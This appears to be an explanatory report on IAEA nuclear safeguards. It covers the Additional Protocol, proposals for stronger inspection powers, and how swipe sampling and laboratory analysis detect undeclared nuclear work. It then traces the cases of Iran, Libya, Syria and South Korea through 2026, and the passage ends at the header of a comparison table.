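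The protocol gives inspectors no stated right to interview people or to see original documents that support a declaration, though testimony and documents were both essential in Iraq. At undeclared places, inspectors must take samples first, which is awkward because weapon research often involves no nuclear material. Goldschmidt says the IAEA sought a voluntary "visit" to Parchin, an Iranian military site, instead of using the protocol, because a visit allowed inspectors to look around.

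The IAEA cannot search a country at will. To visit an undeclared place, it has to know that the place exists and have a question that connects the place to the state's declaration. This takes much less evidence than a special inspection did in practice, but Goldschmidt expects a state with something to hide to dispute whether a press report or an opposition group's allegation is a good enough basis for a visit.

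### Proposals for stronger powers

Goldschmidt argues that a state found in breach should temporarily lose the benefit of these limits. The IAEA's founding statute already gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data and to any person" whose work involves safeguarded material or equipment. Goldschmidt says the agency's staff have not felt able to use this power, so states need to make it explicit.

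The proposal is a Temporary Complementary Protocol, backed by the Security Council. Inspectors could interview people and record the conversations, examine original documents, take photographs and use their own transport. They could inspect undeclared places without first relying on samples. The state would have 24 hours to provide access or answer a request for clarification. These powers would end once the Board confirmed that the outstanding issues were resolved.

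Goldschmidt wants the Council to adopt a general resolution before the next case arises. If the IAEA then found a state in breach and asked for the extra powers, the Council would require the state to accept them. After 60 days, the director general would report whether the state was cooperating. If it was not, the Council would order it to suspend enrichment and reprocessing. If it continued to defy the Council, all other states would end military cooperation with it.

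Agreeing on these steps in advance is meant to make a violator less hopeful that a friendly permanent member will block any penalty. Goldschmidt thinks the Board would probably have reported Iran to the Council in November 2003 instead of February 2006 if such a resolution had been in place.

The negotiating record supports the common argument that states would not have accepted a stronger protocol. The IAEA's early drafts set almost no conditions on the purpose of a visit. Japan, Brazil, Egypt and several others wanted to allow visits only to resolve questions or inconsistencies, which would have ruled out unprompted visits even at nuclear sites. Australia, Sweden and the United States were among those that resisted. The final text lets inspectors enter buildings on nuclear sites without a specific question but requires one almost everywhere else. Hirsch writes that countries with large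 nuclear industries, including Germany and Japan, opposed US efforts to strengthen the draft until the United States promised to apply the measures to its own civilian plants.

This history is good evidence about what every state would accept for itself, but weaker evidence against Goldschmidt's plan, because the plan would apply only to violators and would not need their consent. The main obstacle to the plan is the Security Council. Its permanent members would have to commit before knowing which of their partners might be affected, and any of them could still veto the later resolutions. Goldschmidt concedes that it may seem "quixotic" to design stronger powers when many states have not accepted the existing protocol. The closest precedent is the Action Team's 1991 mandate, which the Council imposed on Iraq just after its defeat in the Gulf War.

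## How dust and swipe samples reveal hidden nuclear work

Under the Additional Protocol, inspectors at a place the state has not declared start by taking environmental samples, so much depends on what dust can reveal. American officials had an early hint of this in December 1990, when Iraq freed its Western hostages, some of whom it had held near nuclear sites. According to *Iraq's nuclear hide-and-seek* (Albright and Hibbs, 1991), analysts removed particles from the hostages, reportedly from their clothing, and found signs that Iraq was running calutrons. Officials did not treat the evidence as conclusive until a defector described the program the following spring.

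The officials would not say what the particles contained. One likely sign was uranium with almost no uranium-235, because very little uranium-235 ends up in a calutron's uranium-238 collector. Commercial enrichment plants of the time left about 0.3% uranium-235 in their waste. Inspectors in Iraq later found 0.06% in a sample from a calutron collector, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress.

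### The first samples and the field trials

Inspectors began wiping surfaces in Iraq because, according to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, bombing had damaged one nuclear site so badly that they could not take conventional samples, so they wiped damaged items with cotton towels. The towels picked up uranium ranging from depleted to highly enriched. In 1991 the first eight inspections brought back 464 samples, including dust, soil, plants, water and building materials. Some contained uranium that did not match anything Iraq had declared.

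The Office of Technology Assessment credits the samples with a key part in disproving Iraq's cover stories. The samples were probably more useful for confirming the calutron program than for finding it, since the defector had already described it. The IAEA soon used the same methods elsewhere, including to check North Korea's account of its plutonium.

Between 1993 and 1995 the IAEA ran 12 field trials in 11 countries that had agreed to help. Inspectors took samples in and around known nuclear sites and sent them to laboratories in several countries.

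| Place | What the samples contained |
|---|---|
| Lucas Heights, Australia | Enriched and depleted uranium in a building whose small centrifuge program had closed 14 years earlier |
| Pelindaba, South Africa | Uranium at levels from depleted to highly enriched, both inside and outside the process buildings |
| Oak Ridge, United States | Plutonium at a uranium enrichment plant |
| Swedish coast | Cobalt-60 from reactors, up to 20 km away |
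| Dounreay, United Kingdom | Traces of reprocessing in vegetation 30 km away |
| Hungary | Cesium, either from leaking reactor fuel or from the Chernobyl accident |

The Australian and American results are the most impressive because they surprised the inspectors, revealing a part of each site's history that nobody had told them about. At Lucas Heights, some of the uranium was more depleted than the declared work could explain, because the operators had first tested their centrifuges with uranium that was already depleted. The plutonium at Oak Ridge had arrived many years earlier as an impurity in uranium recovered from reactor fuel.

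The trials are weaker evidence about hidden plants because the inspectors knew where to go, the operators let them in, and Dounreay released far more than a small secret plant would.

The IAEA concluded that its existing agreements allowed it to take samples at declared sites, and it made this routine in 1996. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that when the Board approved the model protocol in 1997, it also approved sampling at places other than nuclear facilities. The agency decided to concentrate on swipes. A cotton swipe is easier to carry than a kilogram of soil and contains less natural uranium of its own, and inspectors can use it inside the building, where the traces are least diluted.

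### Why traces escape and what they reveal

Most enrichment plants use uranium hexafluoride, a compound that turns to gas when warmed. Small amounts leak from the equipment and react with moisture in the air to form solid particles. Some particles settle nearby, and others are carried into corridors and neighboring rooms by air currents and on people's shoes and clothes. Good filters reduce the amount that gets outside but do not stop all of it. Washing a surface removes many of the particles but rarely all of them.

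Each particle keeps the enrichment level of the gas at the point where it leaked. A plant that makes highly enriched uranium therefore sheds particles at many levels, from depleted waste up to its final product. If inspectors find highly enriched particles in a plant that has declared only reactor-grade fuel, the operator has to explain where they came from.

Two rarer isotopes provide more evidence of the uranium's history. Uranium-236 forms when uranium-235 absorbs a neutron without splitting, so its presence shows that some of the uranium has been in a reactor. The proportion of uranium-234 can help identify the enrichment method, because calutrons and lasers separate it from uranium-235, while other methods enrich both together.

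Plutonium is almost entirely man-made, and its mix of isotopes shows roughly how long the fuel that produced it stayed in the reactor. A short stay leaves little plutonium-240, which makes the plutonium better for weapons. Reprocessing plants are easier to detect than enrichment plants because they chop up spent fuel and dissolve it in acid. This releases uranium, plutonium, radioactive fission products, gases and traces of the solvents used.

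### From cotton cloth to laboratory

The IAEA packs its sampling kits in a clean room. A kit contains gloves, bags and six to ten cotton cloths, each 10 cm square. Before sampling, inspectors wipe their own clothes, so that the laboratory can recognize any particles they brought with them. They then work in pairs, with one handling the used swipes and the other the clean equipment. Wagman's *Detecting Nuclear Material Smaller Than a Pin* describes this procedure as a way to limit contamination.

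The sealed swipes go to the IAEA's laboratories at Seibersdorf, near Vienna. Staff replace the labels with codes so that the analysts do not know which country a sample came from. They screen each swipe for gamma rays without opening the bag. They also use X-rays to make the elements on it fluoresce, which can reveal less than a microgram (a millionth of a gram) of uranium. The screening shows how to handle the swipe safely and which detailed tests are worth doing. At least two laboratories then analyze samples from the same place.

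For bulk analysis, chemists dissolve the whole swipe, add a known quantity of a tracer isotope, and separate out the uranium and plutonium. They then use thermal ionization mass spectrometry, heating each element on a metal filament until atoms come off as ions, which a magnet sorts by mass. This gives the total amount of each element on the swipe and its average isotopic composition.

Particle analysis measures specks of dust one at a time. In the fission-track method, analysts move the particles from the swipe onto clear plastic and put them in a research reactor. Neutrons split some of the uranium-235 or plutonium atoms, and the fragments leave tracks in the plastic. An analyst uses a microscope to find the particles that made the tracks, then picks them out and measures each by thermal ionization. A particle of 90% enriched uranium would leave over 100 times as many tracks as a natural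 one of the same size, so the highly enriched particles, which matter most, are also the easiest to find. But the method needs a reactor and a lot of skilled labor. In the IAEA Bulletin's *Key Tools for Nuclear Inspections* (2002), the head of the IAEA's clean laboratory listed it among the techniques the agency could not afford to set up for itself.

The IAEA's own laboratory uses secondary ion mass spectrometry. A beam of ions knocks atoms off the particles' surfaces, and a mass spectrometer sorts those that come off as ions. The instrument produces one image for uranium-235 and another for uranium-238, in which each bright spot is a particle. Comparing a spot's brightness in the two images gives that particle's enrichment. One automated run can cover several thousand uranium particles.

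### One particle among many

A sphere of uranium oxide one micrometer across is roughly a hundredth as wide as a human hair. In this example, its uranium is enriched to 90% and the oxide has a density of about 10 grams per cubic centimeter.

weight = (π/6) × (1 micrometer)³ × density ≈ 5 picograms (trillionths of a gram)

About 4.4 picograms of this is uranium, or some 11 billion atoms. In 1995, according to the Office of Technology Assessment, laboratories could detect about 5 million uranium atoms and needed about 5 billion for a full isotopic analysis, so a single particle of this size was enough for a full analysis.

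Now suppose that the particle sits on a swipe that also picked up some natural uranium, which is 0.711% uranium-235 by weight. Bulk analysis mixes everything together:

average = (0.711% × natural uranium + 90% × 4.4 picograms) / total uranium

| Natural uranium on the swipe | Average uranium-235 with the particle | Change from natural |
|---|---|---|
| 10 nanograms (billionths of a gram) | 0.750% | 5.5% |
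| 100 nanograms | 0.715% | 0.55% |
| 1 microgram | 0.7114% | 0.055% |

In 1995, thermal ionization instruments could measure the ratio of the two isotopes to within about 0.5%. On the dirtiest swipe, such as one from a plant that handles natural uranium, the particle would have changed the average ratio too little to detect. On the cleanest, bulk analysis would have revealed an anomaly, but the uranium would have looked very slightly enriched instead of weapon-grade.

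Measured separately, the particle is unmistakable. It has nine uranium-235 atoms for every atom of uranium-238, whereas natural uranium has one for every 138.

A single enriched particle is hard to find. A microgram of natural uranium could contain more than 200,000 particles of the same size, and an automated run that covers a few thousand would probably miss the enriched one. Fission tracks help to locate it. Inspectors also take several swipes at each location, and a working enrichment plant should shed far more than one enriched particle. Bulk analysis has the advantage of using the whole swipe, and it is better at finding small amounts of plutonium, which has almost no natural background. In the field trials, bulk and particle analysis gave broadly the same results.

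### How old the material is

When somebody processed the material can matter as much as what it is, especially if a state says that its work ended years ago. Plutonium usually contains some plutonium-241, half of which decays to americium-241 in about 14 years. Chemical purification removes the americium, so the ratio of the two shows how long ago the plutonium was last purified. If a particle has one americium-241 atom for every ten of plutonium-241, the purification took place about two years earlier. If the numbers are equal, it was about 14 years earlier. These dates are right only if the purification removed all the americium and the particle does not mix two batches. *Decay Energy Spectrometry for Improved Nuclear Material Analysis at the IAEA NML* (2024) describes a newer instrument that can measure the same ratio, though in laboratory samples of nuclear material rather than swipes.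 Uranium is much harder to date because it decays so slowly. In the 90% enriched particle above, if 1% of the uranium were uranium-234, only about 6,000 atoms of its decay product, thorium-230, would have built up after 20 years. The IAEA's *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* still lists dating uranium and plutonium in environmental samples among the abilities the agency wants to strengthen.

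### Speed and capacity

The laboratories can now detect less than a trillionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium on a swipe, which is under a quarter of the uranium in the example particle. Wagman wrote in 2022 that particle analysis usually takes a few days and bulk analysis three to four weeks. The whole process takes much longer because samples have to be shipped and screened and then wait for a free instrument, and analysts then have to interpret the results.

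Waits for results have grown longer. The number of environmental samples doubled in a decade, from about 300 to about 600 a year, according to *The IAEA Network of Analytical Laboratories (NWAL) and the Need to Expand* (Balsley, Humphrey and Baude, 2024). The IAEA's own laboratory can handle at most a fifth of them. The rest go to outside laboratories, which belong to a network of 25 in twelve countries and the European Commission. That network also handles other kinds of analysis. It has barely grown, and an average sample took a month longer to process than in 2019. Qualifying a new laboratory takes two to five years, so more money would not quickly end the shortage.

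The IAEA collected nearly 1,000 samples in 2025, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). This figure probably combines swipes with the larger samples of nuclear material that inspectors take to check a state's accounts. In 2021 the agency took over 470 swipes and over 700 nuclear material samples.

These delays limit what swipes are good for. A state that already has highly enriched uranium or plutonium metal could finish its weapon parts long before a laboratory result arrived. Swipes are much more useful against a program that takes years to build, as Iraq's did.

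### False leads from contamination

A particle shows that the material was on the surface, but not how it got there. As instruments become more sensitive, they will more often detect material that has an innocent explanation.

In Iraq, a scientist from an American weapons laboratory apparently left specks from his workplace at several sites, and inspectors collected them as evidence. Other samples contained cesium from Chernobyl. The concrete of one building contained almost as much natural uranium as minable ore. During the field trials, one site yielded a particle of 30% enriched uranium unrelated to any work there, which an earlier visitor may have carried in. The Office of Technology Assessment thought contamination was the most probable explanation for most of the anomalies in the trials.

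Laboratories can also contaminate samples, and several did in the early years. The IAEA now mixes blank swipes and swipes with known amounts of nuclear material in with the real samples, without telling the analysts which are which. If a laboratory reports uranium on a blank, the IAEA knows there is a problem. The IAEA also archives part of many samples so it can repeat a surprising measurement.

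These precautions do not help with dust that was already there when the inspectors arrived. Used equipment can carry particles from its previous owner, a possibility the IAEA later had to consider in Iran. A state could say, truthfully or not, that the enriched uranium on its centrifuges came from a previous owner. To test the claim, inspectors would check whether the particles were only on the imported parts or also on walls, pipes and locally made machines. They would also want samples from the supplier, which might not want to admit the sale.

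A government could scatter contamination on purpose to mislead inspectors. The Office of Technology Assessment considered this possible but risky, because it would make a major search more likely.

### What swipes can miss

Traces are hard, but not impossible, to remove. The Australian building still held them after 14 years. Inspectors have since found uranium at two undeclared sites in Iran, according to The Algemeiner's *IAEA Found Uranium Traces at Two Sites Iran Barred It From*, and at a location in Syria, according to Rudaw. Removing a surface works much better than cleaning it. If a state strips out the walls and floor, removes the soil and puts up a new building, a clean swipe from a new wall shows only that nobody has spread uranium there since the wall went up. Inspectors might do better to sample drains, old foundations or neighboring buildings, or to ask where the rubble went.

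Samples also have to be taken close to the nuclear work. Swipes from a shared corridor in an enrichment plant can be nearly as informative as those from the process room. Outdoors, the particles thin out quickly, and sampling in the trials generally detected research sites from no more than several kilometers away. An IAEA official said in 1995 that routine sampling would easily have revealed Iraq's weapons work in the 1980s. The claim is convincing for Tuwaitha but not for Tarmiya, which inspectors never visited before the war.

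Enrichment is the harder of the two routes to detect from outside. In the trials, water samples were poor at detecting enrichment plants, though moss and lichen did better. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that a small, carefully built plant with good filters, making enough uranium for one or two bombs a year, could be quite difficult to detect.

### Searching a whole country from the air

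Inspectors who do not know where to look could in principle sample everywhere. Water is easier to use than air, because a river collects runoff from a large area and any trace must have come from upstream. In Iraq, the IAEA sampled water, sediment and living things at 50 river stations every two years. It decided that fixed air stations would cost too much and considered mounting air filters on its vehicles instead.

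Air sampling would mainly be used to detect krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in reactor fuel and escapes when a reprocessing plant cuts the fuel open. The gas does not react with other substances, so ordinary filters do not stop it, and it is difficult to trap by other means. In a study in the late 1990s, the IAEA and six member states found that air sampling was the most promising wide-area method and that krypton-85 was a relevant sign of reprocessing, but they warned that a network could be expensive.

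Measurements around a German reprocessing plant at Karlsruhe between 1985 and 1988 show roughly how far away plutonium separation can be detected. Researchers took weekly air samples at five distances and calculated their chance of detecting the separation of 4 kg of plutonium in a week. It was 80–90% within a kilometer, 70% at 5 km, 40% at 39 km and 15% at 130 km. Fuel for weapon-grade plutonium releases about half as much krypton per kilogram of plutonium, so for a bomb program these odds apply to about 8 kg a week, which is one significant quantity.

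This becomes expensive because, by a rough calculation, it would take about 110 stations to put every point in a country the size of Iraq within 39 km of one. Even then, the nearest station to a secret plant might have only a 40% chance of detecting a week in which the plant separated enough plutonium for a bomb. The Karlsruhe researchers had a false alarm rate of up to 3.5% within that distance, which could mean nearly four false alarms a week across 110 stations. A plant that spread the same production evenly over a year would release about a fiftieth as much krypton each week and be far harder to detect.

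Krypton-85 already in the air makes detection even harder. The gas has a half-life of almost 11 years, so some remains from past weapons programs and from commercial reprocessing, mostly in Europe. *Present and future potential of krypton-85 for the detection of clandestine reprocessing* concludes that only plants separating at least one significant quantity a week have a chance of being detected at a feasible cost. It suggests taking air samples at random places around the world and analyzing them in regional laboratories, because a fixed network would be too expensive. According to the study, declared plants would have to cut their emissions before anyone could find smaller secret plants.

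Krypton is more useful when inspectors already have a site in mind. The International Panel on Fissile Materials, a group of independent experts, studied the reprocessing plants at Dimona in Israel and Yongbyon in North Korea and proposed two or three monitoring stations downwind of each. These stations could help confirm that a plant had shut down, but they could not accurately measure how much plutonium a working plant produced.

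The Additional Protocol's provision for wide-area sampling still needs the Board's approval, and there is no sign that the Board has ever given it. Cost is probably the main reason. *A Concept for the Affordable and Rapid Deployment of a WAES Capability*, a proposal from Idaho National Laboratory, notes that the idea has come up many times and that most assessments found it very expensive. Governments would also pay for a network that detects only one of the two routes to a bomb, because enriching fresh uranium releases no krypton-85.

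## How hidden work in Iran, Libya and Syria came to light

Sampling a whole country costs too much, so inspectors need someone to tell them which building to swipe. In Iran, Libya and Syria, the first leads came from outside the IAEA. South Korea's government reported its own undeclared work once the Additional Protocol took effect there.

### Natanz and the dispute over who knew first

In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, told reporters in Washington that Iran was secretly building two nuclear sites. They were a heavy-water plant at Arak and a large complex at Natanz, which the group described as a fuel plant. That December Albright's research institute published satellite images of Natanz and identified it as a centrifuge enrichment plant.

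The group has claimed the discovery ever since. Jeffrey Lewis, an American arms control researcher, argues that US intelligence was already watching the site, and some journalists have reported that Israel passed the information to the group. No government has released documents that settle the question. In each of these accounts, someone other than the inspectors found the site. If Lewis is right, at least one government knew about it for some time without making it public.

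Mohamed ElBaradei, then the IAEA's director general, asked Iran about Natanz in September 2002 and arranged to visit in October, but did not go until February 2003. By then Iran had installed more than 100 of about 1,000 centrifuges planned for a pilot plant, and was building underground halls for more than 50,000.

Building Natanz in secret was not clearly a violation. Under the deadline that the Board adopted in 1992, a state reports a new plant as soon as it decides to build it. Iran had not accepted this earlier deadline, so it still only had to report the plant at least 180 days before uranium arrived, and none had arrived. Iran accepted the earlier deadline within days of the visit.

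### Particles from a Tehran workshop

Iran said its engineers had developed the centrifuges from published literature and computer simulations, without ever testing them with uranium. The IAEA's centrifuge specialists did not believe anyone could have built such a plant that way. Another clue was that about 1.9 kg of uranium hexafluoride was missing from its cylinders, which Iran blamed on leaking valves. The hexafluoride was part of 1.8 tonnes of natural uranium that Iran had just admitted importing from China in 1991 without reporting it.

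The inspectors became suspicious of the Kalaye Electric Company, a workshop in Tehran that Iran said had only made centrifuge parts. Iran restricted access in the spring of 2003 and did not allow samples until August. When the inspectors returned to take them, they saw that Iran had substantially altered the premises since their first visit. The samples still contained highly enriched and low-enriched uranium. Samples from Natanz also contained highly enriched uranium particles, although Iran had not yet fed any uranium into the centrifuges there.

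Iran had either made highly enriched uranium or imported centrifuge parts that were already contaminated with it. Iran gave the second explanation, which meant dropping its claim that it had built the centrifuges without foreign help. In October 2003 it also admitted using the missing 1.9 kg to test centrifuges at Kalaye. In December it signed the Additional Protocol and agreed to apply it before ratification.

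Checking Iran's account of the contamination took nearly two more years because the inspectors needed comparison samples from the supplier. Pakistan handed over centrifuge parts in 2005. That September the IAEA reported that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched uranium particles. The agency could not yet explain all the contamination, particularly the low-enriched uranium.

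The most alarming particles therefore did not show that Iran had made weapon-grade uranium, but they helped to expose tests and foreign suppliers that Iran had denied. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in February 2006. Iran then stopped applying the protocol.

### Fordow in 2009

In September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant. Four days later, the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that their intelligence services had been monitoring the plant, which Iran was digging into a mountain at Fordow, near Qom. Iran had probably learned that the plant had been discovered and decided to declare it first.

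Inspectors visited Fordow in late October. They saw space for about 3,000 centrifuges but no installed machines, and their samples showed no enriched uranium. Swipe samples could not have exposed the plant at this stage because Iran had not started enriching there. American officials argued that the plant was far too small to fuel a power station but large enough to supply a weapons program.

Once again, whether Iran had broken the rules depended on the reporting deadline. In March 2007 Iran had announced a return to the 180-day rule, and the IAEA had replied that a state could not make that change on its own. By the IAEA's reading, Iran should have reported Fordow as soon as it decided to build it, but under the 180-day rule it had declared the plant early.

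### The 2018 archive and four old sites

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a warehouse in Tehran and took tens of thousands of pages and computer files on Iran's past weapons work. Israel shared material from this archive with the IAEA. That September Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the UN General Assembly that Iran had kept nuclear equipment and material in another warehouse, at Turquzabad.

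By February 2019, Iran was again applying the protocol provisionally, this time under the 2015 nuclear deal, which limited its program in return for sanctions relief. Inspectors took samples at Turquzabad that month. Iran had already cleared out the shipping containers there, but the samples contained particles of processed natural uranium.

The IAEA also had questions about three older sites:

- At Varamin, it suspected that Iran had run a pilot plant for uranium conversion until 2003. Iran demolished most of the buildings in 2004.
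- At Marivan, it suspected that Iran had prepared and carried out tests with explosives.
- At Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, it suspected that Iran had worked on a disc of undeclared uranium metal.

In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit Varamin and Marivan. Iran refused for seven months, objecting that the questions were based on material fabricated by a hostile intelligence service. Goldschmidt had predicted this kind of dispute in 2008. After Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, negotiated access in Tehran, inspectors took samples at both sites in August and September. They found uranium at each, about 17 years after the suspected work.

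Lavisan-Shian shows how a state can defeat sampling. Iran had razed the site and removed soil before inspectors first visited in June 2004. Their soil and plant samples contained no nuclear material, and the IAEA warned that the demolition had made detection very difficult. The agency's later conclusions about the metal disc relied mainly on documents.

### The 2025 assessment and the strikes

In November 2024 the Board asked for a full account of these sites, and the IAEA responded with *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran (GOV/2025/25)* (2025), dated May 31. The IAEA concluded that Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Turquzabad were part of an undeclared, structured nuclear program that Iran ran until the early 2000s, and that some of the work used undeclared nuclear material. It judged that in 2003 Iran had used uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian to make explosively driven neutron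 sources, which bomb designers can use in scaled-down tests. Turquzabad had held nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment from 2009 to 2018, and the IAEA did not know where any of it had gone.

The agency also said it had no credible indications that such a program was still running. So the assessment mainly concerned whether Iran's past declarations were complete, though missing material could still matter.

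Iran calls the Israeli documents forgeries. The samples are good evidence against this, at least for the sites where inspectors found uranium. A forger would have had to know which sites held traces of undeclared work, or plant them. The conclusions about Lavisan-Shian are less secure because no sample from the site supports them.

On June 12, 2025, the Board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The vote was 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions. The same day, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA planned to inspect it on June 13, but Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the campaign, which lasted 12 days and destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report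 says* (2026).

### What inspectors could not verify in late 2026

Before the strikes, the IAEA calculated that Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%. At 60%, that amount would contain about 264 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Iran would need to enrich it further for a typical weapon, but most of the enrichment work is done by 60%.

Inspections partly resumed after Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed on procedures in Cairo in September 2025. By November, the IAEA (2025) had visited almost all the undamaged facilities, but none of the bombed ones. All fieldwork stopped in February 2026. A new war began on February 28, and attackers hit nuclear facilities again, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. In June the IAEA (2026) reported that it had resumed fieldwork with one routine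 inspection, at the Bushehr power plant. It inspected the plant again in September.

On September 9, 2026, the Board voted to report Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years. Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) gives the vote as 23 to 3, with eight abstentions. According to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026), the stated reason was Iran's failure to cooperate in the investigation of uranium traces at undeclared sites. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (d)* (2026) called the referral a procedural step that the IAEA's statute required. UN sanctions resolutions were already back in force, so the vote did little to change Iran's legal position.

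Iran's foreign ministry told state television that any non-compliance resulted from the American and Israeli attacks. This cannot explain the June 2025 finding, which came the day before the first attack and concerned much older work. The argument is stronger when applied to inspectors' access since then. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring can't proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refused to discuss inspections while the US president was threatening to bomb its nuclear facilities. Iran also worried that others would exploit information it gave the IAEA.

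Grossi rejected the related argument that inspectors would not be safe. He pointed out that they had worked in Ukraine throughout the war there, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Sounds Alarm on Iran's Nuclear Program* (2026). His answer on safety leaves the concern about targeting unresolved. A government that expects an attack has a reason to hide where its surviving material is, whether or not it plans to build a bomb.

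In its November 2026 report, the IAEA said it did not know the new Isfahan plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material. Diplomats believed the plant was in a tunnel complex at Isfahan, and Grossi had said in March that much of the most highly enriched uranium was probably there too. Inspectors had not confirmed either belief. The IAEA knew the plant existed because Iran had declared it, but could not verify anything about it.

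### Libya and the Khan network

Libya joined the treaty in 1975, and the IAEA inspected its research reactor at Tajura, near Tripoli. In the mid-1990s Libya decided to build a secret enrichment program and turned to Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. Khan had taken centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and used them in Pakistan's weapons program. He later ran a network of companies and middlemen that sold the technology abroad, including to Iran.

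The network offered Libya much more than Iraq's suppliers had sold Iraq. In 1997 Libya received 20 complete centrifuges and parts for another 200. It later ordered uranium hexafluoride and 10,000 centrifuges of a more advanced type. Around the end of 2001 it obtained drawings for a nuclear weapon. Because it bought so much ready-made, Libya did not need the large research centers that might have attracted attention.

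British and American intelligence had penetrated the network. In March 2003, Libyan envoys approached Britain about giving up their unconventional weapons. The talks were still going on in October, when intelligence services tracked a shipment of Malaysian-made centrifuge parts traveling from Dubai to Libya aboard the BBC China, a German-owned ship. The ship diverted to the Italian port of Taranto, where officials removed five containers of parts. Libya then let British and American experts visit, and on December 19, 2003, it publicly renounced its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

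How much the seizure contributed is disputed. Some American officials regarded it as decisive because Libya could no longer deny having a nuclear program. Others stress that Libya made the first approach seven months earlier and had wanted for years to escape sanctions. The timing fits a combination of the two, in which Libya was already looking for a deal and the seizure made it much harder to leave the centrifuges out of one.

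IAEA inspectors arrived in late December, after the decision. They examined equipment, interviewed staff and traced the suppliers. Their samples from centrifuge equipment contained both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium. Libya said it had never enriched uranium and that the parts had arrived contaminated, much as Iran had said. The similarities between the two cases helped the IAEA test both accounts and map the network. Libya also admitted to separating a very small amount of plutonium at Tajura, the site inspectors had been visiting.

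Libya signed the Additional Protocol in March 2004 and acted as though it were already in force. The searchers in Taranto had missed one of the BBC China's containers of centrifuge parts, and when it arrived in Libya that month, Libya reported it.

### Syria's reactor

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a large building near the Euphrates in Syria's Deir ez-Zor province. Israel had obtained photographs of the interior and shared its evidence with the United States, but neither country told the IAEA before the strike. At a briefing the following April, US officials identified the building as a nearly finished reactor that Syria had built with North Korean help. *What the IAEA's latest findings reveal about Assad's secret nuclear program* (Malvisi 2026) reproduces an image from that briefing. ElBaradei protested that inspectors could have established the facts if they had known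 about the building before it was bombed.

Syria removed the wreckage and put up a new building. It let inspectors visit once, in June 2008, and could limit the visit as it liked because it had no Additional Protocol. The inspectors' samples contained particles of processed natural uranium. Syria said the particles came from Israeli missiles, but the IAEA thought this improbable because the uranium in munitions is normally depleted.

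Inspectors also found unexpected particles of natural uranium in samples from a declared research reactor near Damascus, and Syria eventually admitted to small experiments it had not reported.

Syria allowed no more visits to the bombed site. In May 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor that Syria should have declared. The Board found Syria in non-compliance that June and reported it to the Security Council, which took no action. The IAEA never asked for a special inspection.

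The investigation made progress again in 2024, the last year of President Bashar al-Assad's rule. The *EU Statement at the IAEA Board of Governors on Syria* (2025) mentions visits that year to three sites related to the reactor. ABC News' *Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour under Assad* (2026) reports that samples from 2024 contained uranium particles. Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government agreed to open suspected sites.

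Syria's government excavated the reactor site, and in August 2026 inspectors saw that the uncovered cooling system was consistent with a reactor. In July the government had also written to the IAEA about a site the agency did not know about. Grossi told reporters that inspectors had to tear down walls and crawl through narrow passages to reach the material there (ABC News, *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says*, 2026). They found about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. About 55 tonnes was in fuel rods, and the rest was scrap and waste (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN report says Syria was building nuclear reactor*).

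The rods confirm the 2011 judgment. North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon holds about 50 tonnes of uranium, so Syria had roughly one full load for a reactor of that kind. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) also describes the two reactors as similar. But the discovery reflects less well on the inspectors' ability to find hidden material. Syria kept the total stock of more than seven significant quantities of natural uranium hidden for about 19 years after the raid, and nobody outside Syria is known to have found it before the government volunteered its location.

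On September 9, 2026, the Board voted unanimously to close its investigation of Syria, the same day it referred Iran to the Security Council (Liechtenstein, 2026, *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria's past*). The IAEA was still waiting for sample results from two other locations where it had found no nuclear material or equipment. Britain's representative asked for further reports on where the uranium came from and urged Syria to bring an Additional Protocol into force (Farrey, 2026, *Syria*).

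### South Korea's laboratory experiments

South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, and its first expanded declaration was due within 180 days. That August, the government disclosed that scientists at its atomic research institute in Daejeon had used lasers to enrich uranium in early 2000. They had made about 200 milligrams, enriched to an average of 10% and a peak of 77%. The material therefore contained about 20 milligrams of uranium-235, less than a millionth of a significant quantity.

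The follow-up revealed older work, including the separation of less than a gram of plutonium in 1982 and the undeclared production of uranium metal. The government said the scientists had acted without its knowledge.

The IAEA already had grounds to suspect South Korea, because samples it took in the late 1990s at an old research reactor in Seoul had contained traces of plutonium. Before the protocol took effect, the agency had asked to see the laser laboratories, and South Korea had refused. Once inspectors had the right to enter any building on the Daejeon site and wipe its surfaces for samples, staying silent became much riskier for South Korea. The protocol therefore worked partly because it required a declaration and partly because inspectors would follow up with visits.

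In November 2004 the Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance. Iran complained of a double standard. The tiny quantities and South Korea's cooperation were reasonable grounds for the difference in treatment, but the peak enrichment was high enough to make the comparison with Iran awkward.

### The cases compared

| Case | First lead | What inspectors did | What samples showed | Additional Protocol |
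|---|---|---|---|---|
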